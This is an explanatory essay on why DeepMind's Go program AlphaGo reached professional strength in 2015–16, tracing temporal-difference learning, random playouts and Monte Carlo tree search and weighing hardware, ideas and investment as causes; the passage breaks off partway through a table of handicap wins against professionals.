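# Why AlphaGo arrived in 2016 rather than earlier

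## What has to be explained: the game, the dates and three possible causes

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's page on the project, says the victory over Lee came a decade earlier than experts expected. *Human vs Machine*, published before the Lee match in the French research agency's magazine, CNRS News, similarly reported that the field had not expected such progress for another ten years or so.

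AlphaGo can also be seen as late. Researchers had published its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, in 2006, and programs had been learning to judge Go positions from games since the 1990s. Yet for about a decade these parts did not produce a professional-strength player. Three possible causes are that computers were too slow, that nobody had thought of putting the parts together, and that nobody was willing to commit enough people and money to a board game.

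### The game and its tree

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. A player captures an opposing stone, or a connected string of them, by occupying every empty point next to it, and then removes the captured stones from the board. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent. Black moves first, and White receives some points in return (7.5 in AlphaGo's matches). When one player is much stronger, the weaker one takes Black and begins with several handicap stones already on the board. Beginners often learn on a 9 by 9 board, which programmers have also used as an easier target.

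Programmers had found a method for chess by the 1990s. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who had worked together on game programs at the University of Alberta, described it in their July 2014 IEEE Spectrum article, *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* The program lists its possible moves, the replies, and the replies to the replies, as far ahead as the computer allows. It discards lines of play that involve obviously bad moves. It scores the positions at the ends of the remaining lines by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stand. IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

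Go has a far larger tree of possible games than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* article that introduced AlphaGo, gives the size of a game's tree as roughly bᵈ, where b is the breadth (legal moves per position) and d is the depth (moves per game). For chess, b is about 35 and d about 80, giving about 10¹²³ sequences of moves. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, giving about 10³⁶⁰. Other authors give different exponents, but no computer could search either tree completely.

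Every position s has an optimal value v\*(s), the result under perfect play by both sides. In a finished game, this is the score, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In any earlier position, it is the best value the player to move can reach, with the opponent's gains counted as the player's losses. In principle, a full search could find v\* for every position by working backwards from the finished games, but there are too many finished games to do this in practice.

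Silver and colleagues set out two ways of cutting the search tree. A value function shortens it by estimating from a position alone who will win, so the search can stop after a few moves and use the estimate in place of everything below. A policy narrows it by giving each legal move a probability of being played, so the search can spend its time on the likely moves. Looking six moves ahead in Go at full breadth means searching about 250⁶, or 2 × 10¹⁴, sequences. A policy that leaves ten plausible moves in each position reduces that to a million, but those sequences end in the middle of a game, and the program needs a value function to tell which are good.

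Any policy gives a position a value, which is the result to expect if both players choose their moves by that policy. Programs can estimate this value by playing many fast simulated games (rollouts) from the position and averaging the results. The average converges on the policy's value for the position, which can be far from v\* if the policy is poor.

In their survey *Computer Go*, Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), who had both written Go programs, called constructing the value function the biggest obstacle in the field. A chess program can count a queen as worth more than a pawn, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live or die. The simplest method gives each side a point for every intersection it occupies or directly surrounds, but this works only once the players have filled in the whole board. In computer experiments, this took about 720 moves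 on the full-size board. Human players can see which groups are dead, so they agree on the result and stop after about 250. To imitate that judgement, programs had to work out which stones were connected and which groups could survive, often by running small tree searches inside the evaluation. A single mistake about a large group could ruin the whole estimate.

Bouzy and Cazenave also argued that the size of the tree could not be the full explanation. They put the tree of 9 by 9 Go at about 10⁸⁵, much smaller than that of chess, yet the best programs were far weaker than strong humans on the small board. They mention the possible reply that fewer people had worked on 9 by 9 Go than on chess, but reject it in a sentence. That is a little quick, since the reply applies the investment explanation to the small board. By 2014 the top programs matched the best humans on the small board, as Schaeffer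 and his co-authors reported. They did so with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges positions by rollouts and needs no hand-written evaluation. That fits the view that evaluation had been the obstacle, though computers had also become much faster by then.

### Grades and ratings

Go players measure strength in grades. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Up to the amateur dan grades, one grade corresponds to about one handicap stone. Professional grades are closer together, with two or three stones separating 1 dan from 9 dan. Countries and online servers calibrate their grades differently.

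A grade can also overstate a program's strength. Handtalk, one of the best programs of the 1990s, earned a Japanese diploma of 3 kyu, yet in 1998 Janice Kim gave it more than twenty handicap stones and won. Müller beat another leading program, Many Faces of Go, after giving it 29 stones. Bouzy and Cazenave explain that an opponent who knows a program's weaknesses can exploit them in every game.

For finer comparisons researchers use Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into an expected share of wins. If player A stands D points above player B, then

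P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 200 points gives the stronger player about three wins in four. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo and its rivals this way, and fixed the scale by assigning 2,908 points to Fan Hui, the professional whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015. The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines at once came out at 3,140. The difference is 232 points, so D/400 is 0.58, 10^(−0.58) is 0.263, and AlphaGo's expected share of wins is 1/1.263, or 79%. (The formula printed in the *Nature* article has powers of e where the standard scale has powers of 10. Anyone who uses it as printed will get about 64% for a gap of 230 points, while the text of the article correctly gives 79%.)

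AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, counting five informal ones. This doesn't confirm the formula, because the 232 points came from those same ten games, which were the only link between Fan's rating and the programs' ratings. With so few games, an error of two hundred points either way would not be surprising, and it would move all the programs up or down together relative to human players.

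Elo ratings can be compared only within one list, because each list has its own pool of players and its own fixed point. GNU Go, an older free program ranked 5 kyu on the KGS Go server, was rated 431 in DeepMind's tournament, while the European Go Federation's scale puts a 6 kyu player, nominally one grade weaker, at 1,500. Within DeepMind's list, ratings convert into grades quite well, with about 230 points corresponding to one amateur dan on KGS. Four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under the tournament's rules, raised the commercial program Crazy Stone from 1,929 to 2,526, or about 200 points per free move.

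### Three dates

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion from 2013 to 2015, in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits. DeepMind did not announce the result until the end of January 2016, when *Nature* published the article by Silver and colleagues. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, and lost only the fourth game. The October version is called AlphaGo Fan, and the March version is called AlphaGo Lee.

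The main date to explain is October 2015, because a program of professional strength certainly existed by then. Everyone else learned how it worked only in January 2016. By March 2016 the program was playing at a higher level, and that improvement may need its own explanation, because something DeepMind added over the winter could account for the win over Lee but not for the win over Fan.

How early AlphaGo arrived depends on which forecast it is compared with. Silver and colleagues write that people had believed a win over a professional to be at least a decade away, citing works from 2000, 2002 and 2014. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2000 or 2002 would have been right. Only the 2014 work, an article in *Wired* magazine, could make AlphaGo ten years early. Some specialists had already changed their minds by then. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that ten years earlier he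 had not expected to see a program beat the best players in his lifetime, but that he now thought it plausible that one would do so soon.

### What counts as holding the field back

A binding constraint is the missing input that would have brought the result earlier if researchers had had it sooner and nothing else had changed. To test for one, we can imagine giving the researchers of, say, 2010 one thing from 2015, and ask whether a program would then have beaten a professional before October 2015, and how many years earlier. An input can be indispensable and still fail this test. AlphaGo needed electricity, for example, but researchers already had it, so a lack of electricity didn't delay the result.

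Hardware could have affected the date through training compute or playing compute. Training compute is the computation used to produce a program's neural networks, including the games it plays against itself. Playing compute is the hardware and time the program uses to choose moves in a game. It would be strong evidence for the hardware explanation if no laboratory in 2010 could have afforded to train AlphaGo's networks, or if AlphaGo played only at amateur level on that year's machines. A later program reaching professional strength on a computer available in 2010 would be evidence against it, although such programs usually contain later ideas as well.

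AlphaGo's tests give mixed evidence on how much computing power mattered. Silver and colleagues found that going from 8 graphics processors (GPUs) on one machine to 176 across many machines, along with more ordinary processors, raised the program's rating by 250 Elo points. Going from 8 GPUs down to one lowered it by about 700. Extra hardware therefore helped much less once AlphaGo already had 8 GPUs. These figures cover only the computing power used during play, because the networks had already been trained.

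The second possible cause is the idea of combining tree search with learned evaluation (a value function fitted to data or games). The best evidence for it would be a sudden jump in strength when somebody first tried the combination on ordinary machines. Early attempts that gained little would be evidence against it. The general idea was not new in 2015. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver, later the lead author of the *Nature* article, had already combined Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function in 2007, using a simple weighted sum of features of the position. If an idea was missing, it must have been a narrower one, such as using deep neural networks as both policy and value function. That idea may have looked hopeless on slow machines, since such networks take several orders of magnitude more computation than the older methods. DeepMind's tests with parts of AlphaGo removed can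 show how much each part contributed in 2015, but not whether anybody could have made that part work in 2010.

Organisational investment means employing skilled people to work on the problem full time and paying for their machines. If useful methods lay unused in published papers for years, and progress sped up when a large team arrived, that would be evidence for investment. Well-funded failures would be evidence against it. For example, the Japanese government included a Go program in its Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, and the best programs still played like middling amateurs long afterwards. Small teams that match AlphaGo later are weaker evidence against investment than they seem, because copying a published design costs much less than finding it.

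The hardware and investment explanations overlap because money buys hardware. Hardware was the constraint if no laboratory could have afforded the computation, and investment was the constraint if at least one could have but none paid for it.

Two inputs can also jointly delay a result. Suppose a professional-strength program appears as soon as the hardware, the idea and the investment are all in place, so its date is the latest of their three dates. If the hardware was sufficient from 2010, the idea was available from 2012 and the investment from 2014 (the years are invented), then only the investment held the program back, and supplying it earlier would have brought the program forward by two years at most. If the idea and the investment had both arrived in 2014, the program would have appeared sooner only if both had come earlier, so a test that changes one input at a time would miss the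 effect of both.

Real inputs are less rigid than this, because a faster machine can partly make up for a cruder evaluation. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many years sooner each input, or pair of inputs, would have brought AlphaGo than to look for a single cause. The answer may also depend on the period, since Go programmers in 1995 and 2012 may have lacked different things.

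## Up to 2005: learned evaluation and random playouts on slow computers

For decades most Go programmers wrote their evaluation functions by hand. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 and described it in a thesis of 1970. To estimate territory it used an influence function, according to Wikipedia's article *Computer Go*. Each stone spreads a value to the points around it, positive for Black and negative for White, and the totals show roughly which side controls each area. An influence function can't tell a living group from a dead one, so later programs, such as David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go and GNU Go, added stored patterns, small searches for captures and rules about eyes. (An eye is an empty point enclosed by one side's stones, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture.)

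By the 1990s these programs held thousands of patterns and rules. Enzenberger (1996) explains in *The Integration of A Priori Knowledge into a Go Playing Neural Network* that adding more became harder because new rules had side effects and interacted unexpectedly with old ones. Faster computers did little to solve this problem. Brügmann (1993) reports in *Monte Carlo Go* that the newest version of Many Faces held a grade of 12 kyu after years of work and hundreds of games on the Internet Go Server. Even a perfect translation of human knowledge would have limited a program to what its programmers knew, as Galperin (1994) pointed out in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*. A program that learned its value function from games might avoid both problems.

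### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

Gerald Tesauro of IBM showed that learned evaluation could work in backgammon. Backgammon players roll dice and race their checkers along a track, and they can send a lone opposing checker back by landing on it. A win usually counts one point, or two if the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the chances of each result from a given position. After each roll, the program scores every position it can legally reach and moves to the best one.

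A game of 50 or 60 moves gives only one result, and the result doesn't show which moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method of Richard Sutton's, deals with this by using the network's next estimate as a stand-in for the result. Let Yₜ be the estimate after t moves, say White's chance of winning. The program makes a move, the network produces Yₜ₊₁, and the training rule changes the network's weights w by

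Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ, summing over k = 1 to t.

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇Yₖ lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each correction applies to earlier positions. Suppose the estimates for three successive positions are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. The last rise of 0.20 is the error, so the rule pushes up the estimate for the second position, and pushes up the first λ times as strongly. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. With λ = 0, the rule corrects only the estimate just before the new one, so over many games the network learns to judge positions one move from the end, then two moves from the end, and so on.

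Tesauro started with random weights, gave the network only the raw board position, and let it choose the moves for both sides. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (the nodes between input and output) played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Networks that also received Neurogammon's hand-made features became much stronger. In 1991 the first version of TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, which also considered the opponent's replies, lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. The program ran on an RS/6000, an IBM workstation, according to Tech Monitor.

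### The same method in Go

Go researchers took up TD learning almost at once. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, began with a fairly direct copy of Tesauro's design on the 9 by 9 board. Their network had 82 inputs, 40 hidden units, one output and about 3,300 weights. It needed 659,000 games of self-play to become slightly better than Wally, a weak free program.

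They then built the geometry of Go into the network. It applied the same small set of weights to every part of the board, a technique called convolution that the much larger Go networks of the 2010s also used. It treated a position with the colours swapped as the same position seen from the other side. It also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, rather than only the margin of victory, so each finished game supplied 81 training signals instead of one. These design changes allowed a network of fewer than 500 weights to surpass Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, whereas the plain network had needed about 220 times as many.

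The same small network became stronger when it trained against other programs. After 2,000 games against Wally and 1,000 against Many Faces, it could reliably beat Many Faces set to a low playing level. It played the opening better than the rest of the game, where exact calculation matters more.

Enzenberger's NeuroGo used more human knowledge. It treated each connected string of stones as one unit, and hand-written rules determined which units the network should link. Other rules supplied features, such as the number of empty points next to a string, and a separate algorithm identified some groups that could never be captured. Enzenberger trained networks with 3, 12 and 24 hidden neurons per unit, using only self-play on the 9 by 9 board. After about 4,500 games, the largest network matched Many Faces set to level 8 of 20. In 2003 Enzenberger reported that a later version played about as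 well as a 13-kyu program.

Fredrik Dahl's Honte (1999) came closer to AlphaGo's division of labour. It combined conventional search with three networks. One learned from expert games to imitate local shapes, and the other two learned by TD methods to judge the safety of groups and the likely ownership of empty points. Reviewing these programs, van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004) called TD learning promising but saw no breakthrough like the one in backgammon.

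None of these results showed that the programs played well on the full-size board. Schraudolph and his co-authors had checked that weights learned on the small board gave a usable start for training on the large one, but according to the web page *Nici Schraudolph's go networks*, he said the networks were still too slow for full-size Go. Enzenberger also wrote that such experiments would need a lot of computing power.

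### Judging moves by random games

Bernd Brügmann, a physicist in Munich, tried to do without an evaluation function in the program Gobble. It ran rollouts (also called playouts) with nearly random moves and chose the move with the best average score. Its only Go knowledge beyond the rules was a ban on filling in its own eyes. Without that ban, no group would be safe and the games would hardly ever end.

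This can work, although Brügmann admits it sounds hopeless, because some moves are good whenever a player gets to make them. If a certain move saves a large group, Black's average score is higher in the random games where Black makes it, even if both sides play badly everywhere else. Gobble therefore credited a move with the result of every game in which that player was the first to occupy the point, early or late. After 10,000 games from an empty 9 by 9 board, it valued the central points at about 5 points and one of the corner points at 0.9. Beginners' books also advise against playing on the corner points.

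The average score was a noisy estimate because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If scores vary by about 100 points, the program needs about 10,000 games to value a move to within one point. Brügmann's personal computer, which had an Intel 286 processor, took about a minute to play several hundred games. Gobble used several hundred to a couple of thousand games per move and reached about 25 kyu on the small board, somewhat better than a human beginner. Brügmann also saw that the program could record how well each move did after a particular earlier move, then after a particular pair of moves, until in the limit it had searched the whole tree. He postponed this because each extension needed more games than his computer could play.

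Ten years later, Bouzy and Helmstetter had computers fast enough to play those games. Their *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* (2004) describes two programs, Olga and Oleg, which ran 7,000 and 10,000 random games a second on the 9 by 9 board with a 2 GHz processor, roughly a thousand times Gobble's speed. Although they contained almost no Go knowledge, they performed about as well as Bouzy's hand-written program Indigo. They lost to GNU Go by more than 30 points on average, on a board with only 81 points. On the full-size board, Oleg played 50,000 random games per move and lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points.

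This is close to the experiment needed to identify the binding constraint. The compute used during play grew about a thousandfold while the method stayed nearly the same, and the resulting program was still weak. More rollouts only give a more precise estimate of how a position would turn out if both players moved at random. Olga and Oleg kept missing simple tactics, for instance by choosing moves that worked only if the opponent failed to answer.

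Bouzy and Helmstetter tried adding a shallow search before the rollouts, but it made their programs slightly weaker. The programs ran random games after each pair of a move and a reply, and valued each move by the opponent's best reply. One reason this failed is that picking the highest or lowest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one with a large error. If eleven moves are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.6. The search then carries this error into the next level of the tree. Running more games reduces the errors, but only slowly, and there are many move pairs to test. Go programmers needed a different way to combine noisy results in a tree, which Monte Carlo tree search provided in 2006.

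### A learned evaluator inside rollouts

Backgammon researchers had combined learned evaluation with rollouts about ten years earlier. In January 1994, Galperin presented a system in which a learned value function chose the moves for both sides in games simulated on a parallel computer. The system won 75% of its games against the same function playing without rollouts.

*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) tested the idea more thoroughly on IBM's SP1 and SP2 supercomputers. For each legal move, the program played many games to the end, with fresh dice each time and an existing evaluator choosing the moves. It then picked the move with the best average result. A typical position offers about 20 moves, whose values may differ by only a hundredth of a point, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more games per move. Even when it dropped poor moves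 early, the program had to make about a million simulated move decisions to choose one real move.

With 32 processors it could do this in 5 to 10 seconds, provided the evaluator was a very simple network without hidden units. One such network, a poor intermediate player, lost to TD-Gammon by 0.52 points per game without rollouts. With rollouts it lost by 0.01, which is within the margin of error of an even match.

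Networks like TD-Gammon's were at least a hundred times slower, too slow to simulate full games. Tesauro and Galperin therefore stopped each simulated game after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. They measured play by the average number of points lost per move on about 800 test positions, and guessed that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006. Truncated rollouts cut the loss of an 80-unit network from 0.0120 to 0.0027, at 18 seconds a move. The second figure is too low, because the same network had produced the rollouts used to grade the moves. A smaller network with 10 hidden units improved from 0.0152 to 0.0043, at 9 seconds a move. This result is less suspect, and is also better than the guess for the best humans.

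A program that simulates moves with a learned policy and then judges the outcome with a learned value function has much in common with AlphaGo. The idea of joining learned evaluation to simulation was therefore more than twenty years old when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Go programmers had similar ideas. Enzenberger ended the 1996 article by saying that NeuroGo's evaluation should be used in a selective search, and Brügmann had proposed using stored patterns to improve the moves in random games.

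But the backgammon method could not be applied to Go unchanged. It compared only the immediately available moves and built no tree beneath them. Tesauro and Galperin also regarded random sampling as something for games of chance, noting that in a deterministic task one simulated game would be enough, since a fixed policy would always play the same one. Joining evaluation to search in Go required more specific ideas that were still missing. Somebody had to combine Tesauro and Galperin's learned evaluator with Brügmann's deliberately random policy, and add a tree that could cope with noise.

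### Why backgammon and not Go

Tesauro gave several reasons why backgammon suited TD learning unusually well. One was that dice force a program into positions it would not otherwise reach. Go has no dice, so a program that always chooses its highest-rated move when playing itself may see only a narrow set of games. Schraudolph's group and Enzenberger both solved this problem easily by having their programs choose training moves at random, with higher-rated moves more likely.

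Dice also make the value function smoother. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only a little, because much still depends on later rolls. In Go, perfect play has a definite result, and moving one stone by one point can turn a win into a loss. This difference matters less than it seems, because a network can learn the winning chances of imperfect players, which change more gradually. AlphaGo's value network later did something like this.

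The remaining difference between backgammon and Go is harder to overcome. In backgammon, a simple weighted sum of the checkers on each point already plays better than a typical human beginner, so a small network has a good place to start. Tesauro expected such a sum to do much worse in Go, where a stone's value depends on the stones around it. Go also demands more calculation. Schraudolph and colleagues remark that even beginners sometimes look 60 moves ahead, while TD-Gammon came close to the best humans by looking at one or two. A Go program therefore needed both a larger network and a good search, whereas a learned evaluation was nearly enough for backgammon.

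In 1996, a laboratory with IBM's machines could have tried to train a network like TD-Gammon's on full-size Go. In a backgammon game with 55 moves and 20 choices at each, the network has to score about 1,100 positions. In a game of Go with 150 moves and 250 choices at each, it has to score 37,500, or 34 times as many. The speeds that Tesauro and Galperin give imply that a network like TD-Gammon's took about a millisecond per position on one SP1 processor. Training it on 200,000 games would then take two and a half days in backgammon and three months in full-size Go, or about three days in Go with 32 processors working perfectly in parallel. This rough estimate is low, because untrained Go programs play much longer games. A network that needed a thousand times as much computation would have been out of reach, since training it would have kept all 32 processors busy for more than seven years.

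Even with a tiny network, the computation needed during play was a problem. Go has about 12 times as many candidate moves to test as backgammon, and each simulated game takes about 35 times as much computation if the program scores every possible next position at every step. The rollouts that took Tesauro and Galperin's simplest network 5 seconds per move would have taken more than half an hour per move in Go on the same supercomputer. A program could avoid most of this computation by choosing simulated moves with a fast policy, such as one that matches small patterns of stones, and by running fewer simulations of moves that were already doing badly.

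## 2006 to 2014: Monte Carlo tree search reaches strong amateur level

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gave Go programmers what Bouzy and Helmstetter had lacked, a good way to combine noisy rollouts in a tree. Before each move, the program starts a tree that contains only the current position. It then repeats a loop of four steps, often thousands of times. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, describe the loop roughly as follows:

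1. Selection: the program follows moves down the tree from the current position, favouring those that have done well, until it comes to a move it has not tried.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Rollout: it plays a fast game from the new position to the end.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the counts of games and wins for every move it followed in the tree.

The tree grows deeper along promising lines than elsewhere. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has simulated most often.

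The selection rule has to strike a balance. Most rollouts should go to the moves that look best, because those moves decide what the position is worth. But a good move can lose its first few rollouts by bad luck, so the program must sometimes return to moves that look poor. Statisticians had studied this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied a bandit rule at every position in the tree and called the result UCT. In position s, the program selects the move a with the highest value of

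Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / n(s, a)).

Here N(s) is the number of simulated games that passed through position s, n(s, a) is the number of those that continued with move a, Q(s, a) is the share of that smaller group won by the player to move at s, and c is a constant. For a single choice with results between 0 and 1, the theory gives c = √2. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks each time the program tries the move and grows slowly while the program tries others.

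Suppose a position has three moves and the program has simulated 20 games from it:

| Move | Games | Wins | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The program selects C, even though C has lost both its games. If C loses again, its total drops to 1.42, while A and B edge up to 1.38 and 1.51, so B gets the next game. The constant matters a great deal. With c = 0.5 the totals in the table would be 0.92, 0.85 and 0.61, and the program would have selected A. (AlphaGo later used a different formula, in which a policy network influences the size of the bonus.)

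Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of picking a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. But in their tests on small artificial game trees with b moves per position and a depth of d moves, UCT needed on the order of b^(d/2) simulations to find the right move reliably, about the same as the conventional search that chess programs use. At that rate, Go, with 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, would need about 10¹⁸⁰ simulations. UCT could therefore succeed in Go only if it played reasonably well long before the search converged.

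### Crazy Stone, and why it came in 2006

Rémi Coulom, a computer scientist in Lille, built a very similar search into a 9 by 9 Go program called Crazy Stone. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) describes the program's selection rule, which gives each move rollouts roughly in proportion to the probability that it is better than the move that currently looks best. That probability never reaches zero, so the program never permanently rules out a move.

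Coulom also measured the error that had spoiled earlier tree searches. For 1,500 positions, he compared the estimate after a given number of rollouts with a better estimate from twice as many. After 128 rollouts, giving a position the value of its best-looking move overestimated it by 37 points on average, because the best-looking move is often the luckiest one. Averaging all the rollouts underestimated the position by about 3 points, because the average includes bad moves. After 262,144 rollouts, both errors had fallen below one point. Crazy Stone therefore began with something close to the average and shifted towards the value of the best move as rollouts accumulated. UCT uses the average throughout and relies on selection to concentrate the rollouts on good moves.

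On an ordinary PC, Crazy Stone won 25% of 100 games against GNU Go when given 4 minutes per game, and 36% when given 16 minutes. GNU Go used about 22 seconds per game. Crazy Stone still lost most of these games, but Oleg, which used similar rollouts but no tree, had lost heavily. Crazy Stone also won 61% of its games against Bouzy's Indigo.

Brügmann had imagined a tree of this kind thirteen years earlier, in 1993. Coulom (2007) remarks in the slides for his talk *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that nobody took Brügmann's work seriously at the time. Couëtoux and colleagues explain that Gobble was much weaker than the classical programs, so few people saw any point in following it up.

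Hardware was part of the problem. Brügmann's PC played several hundred rollouts a minute, say 500. By 2007 a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 could run 6,000 a second with plain UCT on the small board, 720 times as fast. A programmer in 1993 could still have waited six minutes for 3,000 rollouts and played a game or two, but developing the method would have been much harder. Coulom's measurements took about 524,000 rollouts in each of 1,500 positions, or 786 million in all, and Coulom repeated the process a few times. Each run would have taken three years on Brügmann's computer and a day and a half on the Pentium.

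But a 286 was already old and cheap in 1993, and a laboratory could have used a much faster machine. By about 2000, even home computers were only a few times slower than those of 2006. The mathematics wasn't an obstacle either, since bandit theory goes back to at least 1985 and Crazy Stone used its own selection rule. In the last five years or so before 2006, progress on the small board seems to have been limited by the lack of the idea itself.

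Coulom doubted in 2006 that searching the whole board would be reasonable on 19 by 19, and the results in the 2007 slides support his doubt. With tree search and almost no Go knowledge, Crazy Stone played at about 10 kyu on the 9 by 9 board but only about 30 kyu, beginner's level, on 19 by 19. The larger board allowed too many moves at each turn for the rollouts to cover the tree.

Coulom then gave the program patterns learned from human games. The patterns combined features such as the stones around a point, the distance from the previous move and whether a move captured anything. The program used them to calculate a probability for every legal move, so they amounted to a simple learned policy. Crazy Stone used this policy to choose moves in its rollouts and to limit its tree search to the most likely moves at first, gradually adding others. With the patterns, Crazy Stone reached 2 kyu on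 the KGS server and beat KCC Igo, a rival program, by 15 games to 4. It is unclear from the slides whether hardware or other improvements contributed to the 28-grade jump, but its size suggests that full-board MCTS needed a policy almost from the start.

### MoGo and the first learned value function in the tree

MoGo, written by Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and colleagues at the University of Paris-Sud, combined UCT with hand-written patterns for choosing moves in rollouts. It compared the 3 by 3 area around a point with a small set of useful shapes and played at that point if one matched. MoGo became the top-rated program on a 9 by 9 server and won the full-board event at the 2007 Computer Olympiad.

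Gelly then worked with David Silver, a student at the University of Alberta who later led the AlphaGo project. Silver's program RLGO had learned a value function for 9 by 9 Go by playing against itself. RLGO looks for every possible arrangement of stones and empty points in every small rectangle on the board, from 1 by 1 up to 3 by 3. Each arrangement is a feature with its own weight. The program adds up the weights of the arrangements present and converts the total into a probability of winning. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, sets the weights. The function is linear apart from the final conversion, so it has none of the hidden units of Tesauro's networks. A follow-up paper, *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2008), counts a million features.

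Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tried RLGO in two places, one of which was the rollouts. With little or no randomness added to its moves, RLGO won more than 90% of games against MoGo's hand-written rollout policy. But MoGo's search played much worse when RLGO replaced that policy in the rollouts. With 5,000 rollouts per move against the weakest setting of GNU Go, the search won 49% of its games with the hand-written policy, 9% with RLGO and 9% with purely random moves. RLGO was also slower, at 150 rollouts a second compared with 4,300 for the hand-written policy.

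This surprised Gelly and Silver, who suggested that a policy's particular biases might matter more than its strength. If a policy defends badly in a certain kind of position, for example, the attacker will keep winning the rollouts. Later researchers tried to train policies whose errors on the two sides cancel out. Couëtoux and colleagues report some successes with this approach, mainly on small boards, and some failures.

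Gelly and Silver also used RLGO in the tree. A newly added move has no results yet, so they started it with RLGO's estimate and treated that estimate as if it came from a fixed number of earlier games. Fifty worked best. If RLGO gives a move a 60% chance of winning, the program starts it with 30 wins in 50 imaginary games. If the move then wins only 20 of the next 50 real games, the estimate falls to 50%. A poor starting value can therefore delay the search, but real results eventually outweigh it.

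They combined this with a second improvement, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which applied Brügmann's trick within the tree by crediting a move with the result of every game in which the player makes it, early or late. These estimates are biased because a move's value depends on when the player makes it, but they become available quickly. The program relies on them at first and gives more weight to the ordinary counts as those grow.

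Gelly and Silver played thousands of 9 by 9 games against GNU Go at level 8, with 3,000 rollouts per move. The last column here converts the win rates into Elo points by the standard formula:

| Version of the search | Games won | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| UCT with random rollouts | 1.8% | |
| with MoGo's patterns in the rollouts | 23.9% | 490 |
| with RAVE as well | 60.5% | 275 |
| with RLGO's starting values as well | 69% | 65 |

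The learned value function, RLGO, gave by far the smallest gain. When Gelly and Silver raised the number of rollouts from 3,000 to 10,000, the win rate of a version with hand-written starting values rose from 69% to 82%, or about 70 Elo points per doubling. RLGO's gain was therefore equivalent to roughly one doubling of computer speed, or slightly less because it slowed the search by about a sixth. Gelly and Silver found RLGO better than the hand-written starting values, but probably not by much, since the hand-written version is also listed at 69% with 3,000 rollouts. MoGo used the hand-written version to reach its highest server rating, 2,320.

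The MoGo team later removed the learned values. Couëtoux and colleagues, including Olivier Teytaud of that team, write that nobody had reproduced the gains. The article still won a prize for lasting importance at a machine-learning conference in 2017. *Seminal Ideas from 2007* (Ukhanova, 2017), a Google post about the award, places it among the work that led to AlphaGo.

In 2007, nine years before the Lee Sedol match, researchers published work that combined MCTS with a learned value function, and they ran it on a desktop computer. Playing strength rose by only 65 points, on the small board, which suggests that the general idea was not the missing input. Programmers still lacked an evaluation worth more than 50 rollouts. A sum of 3 by 3 patterns could not provide one, because whether a Go group lives or dies often depends on stones much further apart.

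### From nine handicap stones to four

In 2000 the best programs had not yet won with nine handicap stones against young players of about student-professional strength. In August 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the 8-dan professional Kim Myungwan with nine stones. Couëtoux and colleagues list later wins against professionals on the full-size board, including these:

| Date | Professional | Handicap stones | Program |
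|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 | MoGo |
| September 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 | Crazy Stone |
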